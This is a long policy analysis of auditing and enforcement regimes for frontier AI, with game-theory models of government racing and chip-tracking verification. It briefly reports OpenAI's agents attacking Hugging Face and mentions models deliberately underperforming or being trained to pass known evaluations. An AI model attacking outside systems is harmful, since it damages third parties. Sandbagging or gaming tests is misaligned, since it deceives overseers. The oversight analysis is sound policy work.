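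SB 813 doesn't require developers to use a designated organisation, and the office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer might still want an audit because the bill makes the audit relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm caused by a model. Each designated organisation must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but doesn't have to report what it found at individual companies.

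The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before they sell or carry out an audit of a company's controls for complying with California law. They must describe their methods and qualifications, but they don't have to pass an examination. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The audit report goes to the company that ordered it.

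CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators weakened one safeguard before passing the bill. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while the audit is under way. An auditor who hopes to join a developer at several times the salary can therefore start negotiating as soon as the audit ends. The law does bar auditing firms from assigning people who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months, and from auditing systems the firms helped design.

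The draft Great American AI Act would go further than either state. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), CAISI's director would license and oversee verifiers, and large frontier developers would have to hire one. The Office of Rep. Trahan says verifiers would continually assess whether a developer's framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A verifier could therefore criticise a framework as too weak even if the developer followed it perfectly, which an Illinois auditor has no duty to do.

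Transformer points out that the developer would not have to act on that criticism. By the summer of 2026, the bill's sponsors had not introduced it, and it had already lost the support of most Democrats because it proposed to override state laws. If Congress passed a similar audit requirement, Illinois could let developers satisfy its own law by complying with the federal one.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

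In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed in July 2026 that the US create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, so the body would supervise his own company. Its funding would come mostly from the industry and would be enough to hire leading specialists and pay for large-scale testing. The federal government would oversee the body, whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

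At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the US. Developers would help design the early tests, but Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

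Under this plan, a single body would inspect every developer, so none could choose a more lenient inspector. The plan would also identify frontier models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, instead of by training compute. This would cover a highly capable distilled model that a compute threshold missed. A developer might make its model score badly on purpose to avoid inspection, although Hassabis expects companies to value the prestige of being called a "Frontier Lab".

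FINRA has much more government backing than the proposed body would have at the start. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that it enforces securities laws passed by Congress and that the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its work and must approve it. Even so, the advocacy group Better Markets, which they quote, finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, and expects a similar body for AI to do worse without the backing of a government agency. Hassabis's plan provides for federal oversight, but until Congress sets rules for frontier models, the overseers would have no statutory safety standard to enforce.

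Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026 (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days after he published the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA (recounted in Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed the idea among those policymakers and commentators had suggested.

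### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that third-party evaluators should work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment.

An evaluator who works inside an AI company all year can see conduct that a yearly audit or a test of the finished model would miss. Someone with access to OpenAI's logs in July might have noticed that its agents were attacking Hugging Face before Hugging Face noticed. The evaluator could also check whether a company paused training on the day it said it would.

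But no US law requires these placements, so a company can decide whom to admit, what they see and what they may publish. It can also end the arrangement if it dislikes the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants too, but it employs them, and a plant's owner cannot dismiss them. To give AI evaluators the same protection, a government would have to grant them a legal right to stay and an authority to report to.

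### A market for regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a broader case for private inspection in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the speed and expertise to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies that regulate themselves aren't accountable to the public. In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators write their own rules and compete for customers, so they have an incentive to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the government's targets.

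Competition could also make private regulators lax, since a company may prefer the least demanding one. Hadfield and Clark would have the government prevent this by checking results and withdrawing licences from regulators that miss their targets. The government would therefore still need people who can tell a good regulator from a bad one. It may need fewer of them than if it inspected every developer itself, but they would have to be at least as skilled as the regulators' staff.

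How hard it is for a government to supervise private regulators depends on the outcome they are meant to achieve. A government can judge the regulator of a self-driving car company by counting crashes per million miles. If the outcome is preventing a catastrophe that has never happened, a careful regulator and a negligent one will have the same record until something goes wrong. Officials would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes the expertise the government was trying to do without. The draft Great American AI Act gives this job to CAISI, so the $100 million it would authorise for the centre would have to cover supervising verifiers as well as testing models.

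### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 factories. They randomly selected about half of these for a new system:

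- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the factory.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of the factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement.

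The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, they couldn't measure how much each part contributed.

### Applying the result to AI auditors

Illinois and California both prohibit developers from making an auditor's fee depend on the audit's result. This prevents the crudest form of bribery, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the following year, so the auditor has much the same reason to please its client as auditors in Gujarat had under the old system.

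Suppose an auditor has n clients, each worth V in future profit, and a client will drop it for reporting a breach. Honesty then costs the auditor V. If it hides the breach, the state re-inspects with probability r, discovers the lie and withdraws the auditor's licence, which costs it all n clients. Lying therefore costs rnV on average, and honesty is cheaper if

r > 1/n.

Suppose an auditor loses a client by reporting honestly, but loses its licence and all its clients if the state re-inspects and finds that it lied. An auditor with 50 clients then has reason to be honest if the state re-inspects more than 2% of its audits. For an auditor with three clients, the state has to re-inspect more than a third. An auditor with only one client is no better off being honest even if the state re-inspects every time, because it loses that client either way. There are only a handful of frontier developers,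 so each auditor would have few clients, and occasional re-inspection would deter dishonesty much less than in an industry with hundreds of factories. Fining dishonest auditors as well as removing their licences would help.

Random assignment solves the problem more directly. If the client can't choose next year's auditor, an auditor no longer loses future business by reporting honestly, and even rare re-inspections are enough. But a random draw needs several qualified candidates. If only four firms could audit OpenAI and two were excluded because they had recently worked for it, the other two would each have an even chance of getting the job every year. The state would also hesitate to withdraw a licence from one of only four qualified firms.

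Paying auditors centrally is easier to copy. Illinois already charges each large frontier developer a share of the state's cost of administering its AI law. It could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. This would require an amendment but no additional experts. The pay would have to be high enough to attract good auditors, and officials would still need to choose them or pick them by lottery.

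Repeating the measurements would be harder for an AI model than for a chimney. An engineer can return to a chimney with the same instrument, but if a second evaluator of a model gets a different result, the reason may only be that they made different choices, such as how to score cheating. Re-inspection works better for the factual parts of an audit, such as whether the dates in a log show that a company tested a model before its staff used it. This requires the first auditor to keep the evidence. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documentation supporting their results for at least ten years, but the Illinois law lets developers forbid auditors from keeping materials.

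Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could order factories to close. If an auditor in Illinois reported a developer's first breach, the developer would face only a fine that is trivial for a company of its size. The same findings would matter far more if they reached the EU's AI Office, which can impose larger fines and restrict a model.

### Who could do the audits

Few organisations outside the developers and governments have evaluated frontier models in depth. METR and Apollo are among the best known. METR has declined payment from developers for its evaluations, which avoids one conflict of interest, but it has relied on developers for access to models and for free computing credits. It also has a contract with the AI Office. A regulator with legal powers can get its evaluators access that a company might otherwise refuse, but a company unhappy with METR's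 work for the Office could stop inviting it to do voluntary evaluations.

The Illinois law bars an audit if the auditor or the company has a "financial interest" in the other. It allows ordinary fees but doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free computing from the company would count. A strict reading could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, while a loose one could allow auditors who depend on the company for their research.

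Checking compliance with a framework requires fewer rare specialists than testing for dangerous abilities. If each audit took ten people three months, auditing six developers every year would require 15 full-time people, equal to a sixth of UK AISI's technical staff. Much of the work would be reading records and interviewing staff, which ordinary auditors know how to do. MultiState calculates that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half from the law's passage to build the necessary expertise.

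Large accounting firms are obvious candidates. Illinois accepts auditors with experience of "employing or contracting with" people who understand frontier safety, so an accounting firm could bring in specialists. AB 1405 lets licensed accountants follow their existing professional rules instead of its own rules on independence. But accounting firms have business ties to AI developers. PwC, for example, agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. If OpenAI chose PwC as its auditor, Illinois would have to decide whether that arrangement was a financial interest.

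## Why competing governments hold back from enforcement

Governments could fix many of these weaknesses through ordinary laws or budgets, for example by paying auditors centrally, hiring more testers or raising the fines. But a government that enforces strictly takes on the disadvantages itself, while everyone shares the main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe. If it makes its developers stop and test while a rival government does not, its companies may lose customers and investment, and its armed forces may lose access to the best AI.

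Rival governments are in much the same position as rival developers. But a public authority can fine companies on its territory and so change their incentives, whereas nobody can fine the United States or China for letting their companies skip safety tests. Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the most extreme risks from AI. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which states should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against irreversible harm. Even if they are right, nobody enforces that duty, so it doesn't change governments' incentives.

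### Three games between governments

Suppose two governments can each either enforce safety norms on their own developers (restrain) or let those developers break the norms to move faster (race). Each government's payoff is R if both restrain, T if it races alone, P if both race, and S if it restrains alone. The ranking of these payoffs determines which game the governments are playing.

| Game | R | T | P | S | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing |
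|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Race | Race |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | Restrain | Race |
| Chicken | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | Race | Restrain |

As with developers, governments in a prisoner's dilemma will stop racing only if the payoffs change, for example through a penalty. In a stag hunt, good evidence about the rival may be enough.

Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Both governments do worst if both race, but each would like to race while the other holds back. With the payoffs in the table, a government does better by holding back only if the chance that its rival will hold back is below two-thirds. Reassurance can therefore backfire, because a government that is confident its rival will hold back has a reason to race. Each also gains by publicly committing to race before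 the other does, but if both commit, both get 0.

Competition over AI could fit any of three games, depending on what governments believe. If they think a race is fairly safe and the prize is large, they face a prisoner's dilemma. If they think that even racing alone would probably end badly, they face a stag hunt. If each believes it could race safely alone but would rather lose to its rival than have both cut corners, they face a game of chicken.

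### How much trust restraint requires

In a stag hunt, a government's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. Call that chance q. A government that restrains gets R with probability q and S otherwise, while one that races gets T with probability q and P otherwise. Restraint pays if

qR + (1 − q)S > qT + (1 − q)P.

Rearranging gives q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S), or

q > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

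Here P − S is what a government loses by holding back when its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing when its rival holds back. With the stag-hunt payoffs in the table, the threshold is 2/(4 + 2), or one-third. If mutual racing becomes more dangerous and P falls from 2 to 1, the threshold drops to one-fifth.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) base an argument for cooperation on this effect in *The Manhattan Trap*. They write about artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at almost every mental task. Like people who want the US to race to build it, they assume that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that these same premises make a race extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first. A system able to overwhelm armies would be a catastrophe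 if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, they could use it to overthrow their own country's democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They add that the more valuable mutual restraint is compared with mutual racing, the less states need to trust each other before choosing restraint.

The formula does not include that gap, R − P, so whether the claim holds depends on why the gap widens. It holds if danger lowers only P, as in the example above. It also holds if the danger arises whenever anyone races and lowers T, P and S by the same amount. Subtracting 1 from each leaves P − S at 2 but raises R − T to 5, so the threshold falls from 33% to 29%.

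But a decisive military advantage also makes it worse for a state to hold back when its rival does not. If P is 1 and S falls from 0 to −6, the threshold rises from 20% to 64%, even though the gap between R and P is still 9. Katzke and Futerman's military premise increases both the shared danger, which makes cooperation easier, and the fear of subjugation, which makes it harder.

The paper's payoffs suggest that states need very little trust in each other to hold back, but the printed table seems to contain an error. It gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to the state that races against it, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the other state did. The text describes the opposite. With the two numbers swapped, holding back is the better choice if a state thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one-ninth.

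### When racing stops paying

Governments can consider how far to trust each other only once the danger of racing outweighs the prize. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), calculates when it does. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In the report's model, exactly one of two countries builds AGI. The winner gets A and the other gets B, but if either country accelerates by neglecting safety, both lose c. Countries that move at the same pace have equal chances of winning, while a careful country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, x.

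In this model, accelerating against a careful rival brings a country a gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger and a stag hunt if the loss is larger. In the stag hunt, each country holds back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is greater than the gain divided by the loss. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. If the loss is 1, both countries accelerate. If the loss is 4, each holds back when it sees more than a 50% chance that the other will, and if the loss is 8, the threshold falls to 25%.

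Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Cautious development can then bring better returns before AGI arrives, and these count for more while AGI seems distant. Suppose accelerating would gain 2 and cost 1, and each country commits to one strategy from the start. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the returns from caution have to be only 0.11 higher per round than those from accelerating. If the chance is 50%, they have to be 1 higher. On this account, restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, when governments would need it most.

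The model assumes that both countries agree on every number. In practice, one government might put c at 1 and the other at 8. The second would then need a good reason to expect restraint from a rival that sees no point in it.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, expresses the same boundary as a probability. If winning has a value of W, disaster −D and mutual restraint zero, racing alone beats mutual restraint only while the chance of disaster is below W/(W + D). The boundary is 10% for someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad. One commenter objects that a leader might value victory far more than these examples assume, perhaps hoping that superintelligence would greatly extend human life.

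The harm from losing to a rival doesn't affect this boundary, but it does affect how much trust cooperation requires. In an example where W is 1, D is 9, the chance of disaster is 20%, and the governments are equally likely to win if both race, a harm of 1 from losing means a government should hold back when its rival is more than 44% likely to do so. A harm of 3 raises that threshold to 62%. Both cases are stag hunts, but rivals that fear each other more will find it harder to cooperate.

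Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because a race adds to the risks of nuclear war, misuse and loss of control. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the winner may not dominate for long. Rivals could steal the model, distil it or sabotage its data centres.

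Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but their numbers make only a weak case for restraint. Racing and restraint have the same payoff against a restrained rival, and racing has a higher payoff against a racing one, so even slight doubt about the rival favours racing. If the payoff for racing alone were 2, a government would do better to hold back whenever it thought its rival more than 50% likely to do the same. They warn readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size. Much of their argument relies on a separate claim that when one government races, its rivals become more likely to race. In 2025 they doubted that a real race had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved freely between countries.

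### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the risk

Unlike the models described so far, which treat safety as all or nothing, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how careful to be. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between them, so at full enmity it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

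The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster when µ is 1.5.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Knowing more about capabilities raises the risk because teams can see when cutting safety will help them. Two fully hostile teams that know neither team's capability both choose a safety level of 0.75. If each learns only its own capability, the weaker ones take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader knows how close its nearest rival is and cuts safety just enough to stay ahead. When the teams are fully hostile, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster.

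The result depends on the strong assumptions that less safety always means more speed, that the first success ends the race, and that the teams cannot make a binding agreement. It also concerns knowledge of the teams' progress, whereas an inspector could confirm that a state tested its models without revealing how capable they are. Such confirmation could help governments cooperate, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. They expect that reducing enmity, for example through joint projects or shared technology, would help in every case.

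### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar contest to argue that a state could halt work on superintelligence out of self-interest alone. Each of two states either pauses or races. Racing makes a state faster, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the winner's advantage. Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of a disaster at 0, which at full enmity is no worse than a rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues let the cost of catastrophe, C, be as high as a state judges it to be, so a catastrophe can be far worse than losing.

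When the two states are equally capable, the formulas give two tipping points. Below the lower one, both states race. Between the two, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above the higher one, each pauses whatever the other does.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty about the technology | Stag hunt begins at C = | Both pause from C = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
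| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A state would therefore consider a mutual pause once it thought catastrophe was 1.6 times as bad as victory was good. It would pause alone only if it thought catastrophe was almost nine times as bad. More uncertainty lowers both thresholds because a sprint is then less likely to decide the result.

Suppose instead that one state leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 boost from racing, with the other settings as in the first row. The leader pauses whatever its rival does once C passes about 1.4, but the follower keeps racing to try to overtake it until C reaches 3.6. Both pause above 3.6, a much lower threshold than for equally matched states.

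The model's most important assumption is that a state that pauses can still build superintelligence without any risk, which makes pausing equivalent to slow, perfectly safe development. A real moratorium would also delay the benefits, and careful development would still carry some risk, so a mutual pause would be less attractive than the model suggests. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of researchers, whose results vary widely, and the paper has not undergone peer review. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion, that adding shared risks which build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

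Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates but think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite opinion polls, statements by scientists, the international declaration at the 2023 Bletchley summit and President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to share safety test results with the US government. The order is now evidence against that trend, because the Trump administration revoked it, as Druzin and colleagues note. An election can quickly change how dangerous a government considers AI.

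### Evidence that rivalry weakens enforcement

The European Union fits these models poorly, because it has no frontier developer and would not lose a lead by enforcing its rules. But it risks retaliation from the United States, whose companies it regulates. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

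A threat like this can deter a regulator much as a fine deters a company. Suppose the Commission believed that fining an American AI developer with $40 billion in revenue carried a 10% chance of tariffs that would cost European exporters $20 billion. The expected cost would be $2 billion, more than the largest fine the Commission could impose on that developer. The Commission doesn't fine companies to make money, but it would need to expect a large gain in safety to consider the case worthwhile.

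It is less clear whether the threats have worked. The Commission began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on schedule, days after Trump's warning, and sent its first requests for information three weeks later. But the New York Times found that von der Leyen and her colleagues were undecided about going further, partly because they feared the geopolitical consequences. This report is the most direct evidence that rivalry affects European enforcement, though it describes officials' worries and not a case they dropped.

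The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. The rules were due to apply from August 2026 and will now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Competition is one possible reason, but there are others:

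- The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were unfinished, so companies would have had to guess what the law required.
- Compliance would have been expensive, especially for smaller European companies.
- Some governments and businesses doubted that the rules were clear or well designed.

The EU delayed rules that also fall on many European companies, but it kept the enforcement date for its rules on general-purpose models, which mostly bind American companies. If fear of Washington had driven the delay, the general-purpose rules would have been the obvious ones to postpone. The EU's choice fits unfinished standards and concern for domestic industry better than American pressure. Concern for domestic industry is itself partly about competition, so the explanations overlap.

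Trump rejected "globalist" regulation of AI in November 2026. Rivalry with China may have contributed, but the word expresses hostility to outside authority, which a president could feel even without a strong rival. Companies also have their own reasons to mention China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has argued that particular rules, including limits on the use of copyrighted material, would hurt America's chances in the race. A government may repeat this argument because it fears China or because it wants to give its companies what they want.

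Despite its rivalry with other governments, Washington has not always left its own AI companies alone. In June, officials used export controls to suspend Anthropic's models, citing national security. A government in a race may be much more willing to restrain a developer when it fears that foreigners will benefit than when the main danger is to everyone.

### The case against strict enforcement

Some governments may hold back because they think strict enforcement would do harm. METR's conflicting estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability showed that regulators still lack reliable measures of what they would be enforcing. A strict rule based on a poor measure could punish careful developers and reward those that are good at passing tests. The rule may also be hard to replace once companies have built their procedures around it.

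Delay also has drawbacks, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, present the argument for speed fairly. Advanced AI could help cure diseases and raise living standards, and people who need those benefits lose by waiting. Slowing development may also slow safety research, because researchers learn most from studying powerful models and can use those models as assistants.

They reply that if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also tests for danger, which is of little use if nobody can stop after a bad result. The reply is persuasive for research that takes calendar time, such as long laboratory studies, but weaker for work that requires more capable models.

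Restraint may also give a less careful state the lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a moratorium by the US alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Katzke and Futerman favour cooperation, but they give an example in which a rational state would race. In it, the US thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the US considers both results equally bad, building is the safer choice. It should hold back only if it can reduce the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%.

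Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests when this fear is justified. Suppose that teams know each other's capabilities, each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and a law requires total safety, a level of 1, from the leading team only. The second team can then win with any safety level below 1 minus the leader's lead. If the lead is 0.8, the second team wins with a safety level of about 0.2, which raises the risk of disaster to about 80%, from 20% if the leader had raced. If the lead is only 0.2, the second team can win with a safety level of almost 0.8, and the risk falls from 80% to about 20%. In this model, binding the leader is therefore dangerous when its lead is large. When the lead is small, binding the leader makes the world safer but also makes it lose the race, so a government thinking only of its own country would still refuse.

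Enforcement by one government may still work despite this competition, because rules set in a large market can spread to other countries. A developer that sells in the EU must meet EU rules there, and it will follow them everywhere if that is cheaper than making a separate version. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It should work well for safety tests, since the model tested for the EU is the same one the company sells elsewhere. It works less well for restrictions on what a model can do or when it comes out, because a company can apply those in Europe alone or release the model there later. The effect also depends on how much of its revenue a developer earns in the EU, since it will accept stricter rules to keep a fifth of its revenue than to keep a fiftieth.

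Rivalry can even lead states to build the capacity that enforcement needs. A government that fears foreign AI wants to know what foreign models can do and to learn early what its own companies have made. CAISI has published security flaws in Chinese models, and Trump ordered a classified process for measuring cyber abilities after new American models alarmed officials. Britain opened its AI safety institute in November 2023, the US followed, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the EU had agreed to form a network of such institutes, as Roussel and colleagues recount. Imitation and prestige could explain that spread as well as rivalry. Testers working for national security may also keep their findings secret or examine foreign models more closely than domestic ones. Still, experts who can find dangerous abilities in Chinese models could use the same skills to test American models if the government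 asked them to.

### Is low capacity a cause or a choice?

A government that enforces weakly may lack the staff and knowledge to do better, or it may have decided not to acquire them because it doesn't want to hold its companies back. An outsider sees a small, overworked agency in both cases, but several kinds of evidence could help tell them apart.

| Evidence | Points to inability | Points to choice |
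|---|---|---|
| Unfilled work | The government funds posts and can't fill them | The government doesn't fund the posts |
| Existing experts | They have more cases than they can handle | Officials ignore or suppress their findings |
| New staff | Investigations increase once they have settled in | Investigations don't increase |
| Timing | Cases slow down when specialists leave | Cases slow down after trade threats or lobbying |

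Britain is the clearest case of a government choosing to hold back from enforcement. UK AISI has no power over developers, and a shortage of experts cannot explain this because it has plenty of technical staff. But competition may not be the motive. Ministers may instead value the cooperation of companies, which could refuse access to an institute that had the power to punish them.

The US government also holds back largely by choice. It could easily afford the money CAISI needs, and officials told the centre to stop publishing evaluations it was able to produce. These facts don't show whether the officials were motivated by concern about China, the wishes of domestic companies or the secrecy of cyber methods.

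The EU's limited enforcement capacity appears to reflect both inability and choice. The AI Office has had trouble filling posts, which suggests inability. But the Commission set the office a low staffing target in 2024, and governments and the Parliament decide its budget. The shortage they chose then constrains the office now, because money approved today may not produce an experienced inspector for a year or two.

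Low technical capacity can also affect what a government wants. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country races or holds back depending on how harmful it believes an accelerated race would be. A government without testers has to rely on companies, campaigners or guesswork for that estimate. If it underestimates the harm, it will see a prisoner's dilemma where a better-informed government would see a stag hunt, and it will have no reason to pay for testers who could correct the mistake. Better testing could also show that the danger is smaller than feared, which would make holding back from enforcement easier to defend.

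The EU's 2027 budget could help show whether staffing or politics is the main obstacle to enforcement. Soares reports that the Commission's request for 38 more AI Office posts depends on that budget. If the EU funds the posts and the Office then opens cases it had put off, staffing was probably the main obstacle. If the new inspectors arrive and the Office still avoids the largest American developers, particularly after further threats from Washington, the obstacle was probably political. If the EU refuses the money, a refusal based on objections to burdening the industry would reveal much more about its position on AI than one caused by general spending cuts.

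## Verifying and enforcing an agreement between governments

Even if the United States and China both preferred holding back to racing, each would hesitate to sign an agreement limiting AI development unless it could check that the other was complying and respond if it wasn't. The agreement would need a limit that inspectors can measure, a count of the chips and data centres that could be used to break it, checks on what those chips are used for, a way to find undeclared sites, and a response to a breach. Researchers have worked mostly on monitoring known chips, and much less on finding hidden ones.

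### A limit that inspectors can measure

Most proposals would limit training compute, because it depends on hardware that inspectors can count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set specific compute thresholds. The strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Another would ban runs above 10²⁵. The other two would both require a licence above 10²⁵ and ban runs above 10²⁷. The model in the earlier example, trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, would be illegal under the two stricter proposals and need a licence under the other two.

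Two of the proposals also limit how fast a group of chips can work. The lower limit, 10¹⁹ operations a second, is roughly the combined peak speed of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips. Inspectors could check this limit by counting chips. To check a limit on a whole training run, they would also have to find out how long the chips worked on the same model. Neither kind of limit would reliably catch a distilled model.

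### Tracking chips and checking their use

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever there are enough chips to break the agreement, those chips must be under control. They divide the work into three tasks:

- Prevent uncontrolled acquisition, by making sure every new AI chip goes to a monitored site.
- Detect hidden capacity, by finding existing chips that their owners didn't declare.
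- Prevent escape, by making sure nobody uses a monitored site for banned work.

Controlling new chips is feasible today because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. If inspectors lost track of the chips, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. Koopmanschap and Barten think no country could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips in the next few years.

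At a monitored site, inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras and measure the chips' power use and network traffic. They could also repeat part of a declared training run and compare the results with the developer's records. If they still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, they could switch those chips off and check that they stayed off.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to be enough, but they assess only whether the technology could work. A government might refuse to let foreign inspectors into data centres that also serve its armed forces. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not explain how the US and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

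### Finding hidden sites

Hidden sites are the hardest part of the scheme. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings housing only about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Investigators could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million chips, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

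Whether inspectors could find such a site depends heavily on its size.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an outside observer could see | Known data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
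| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

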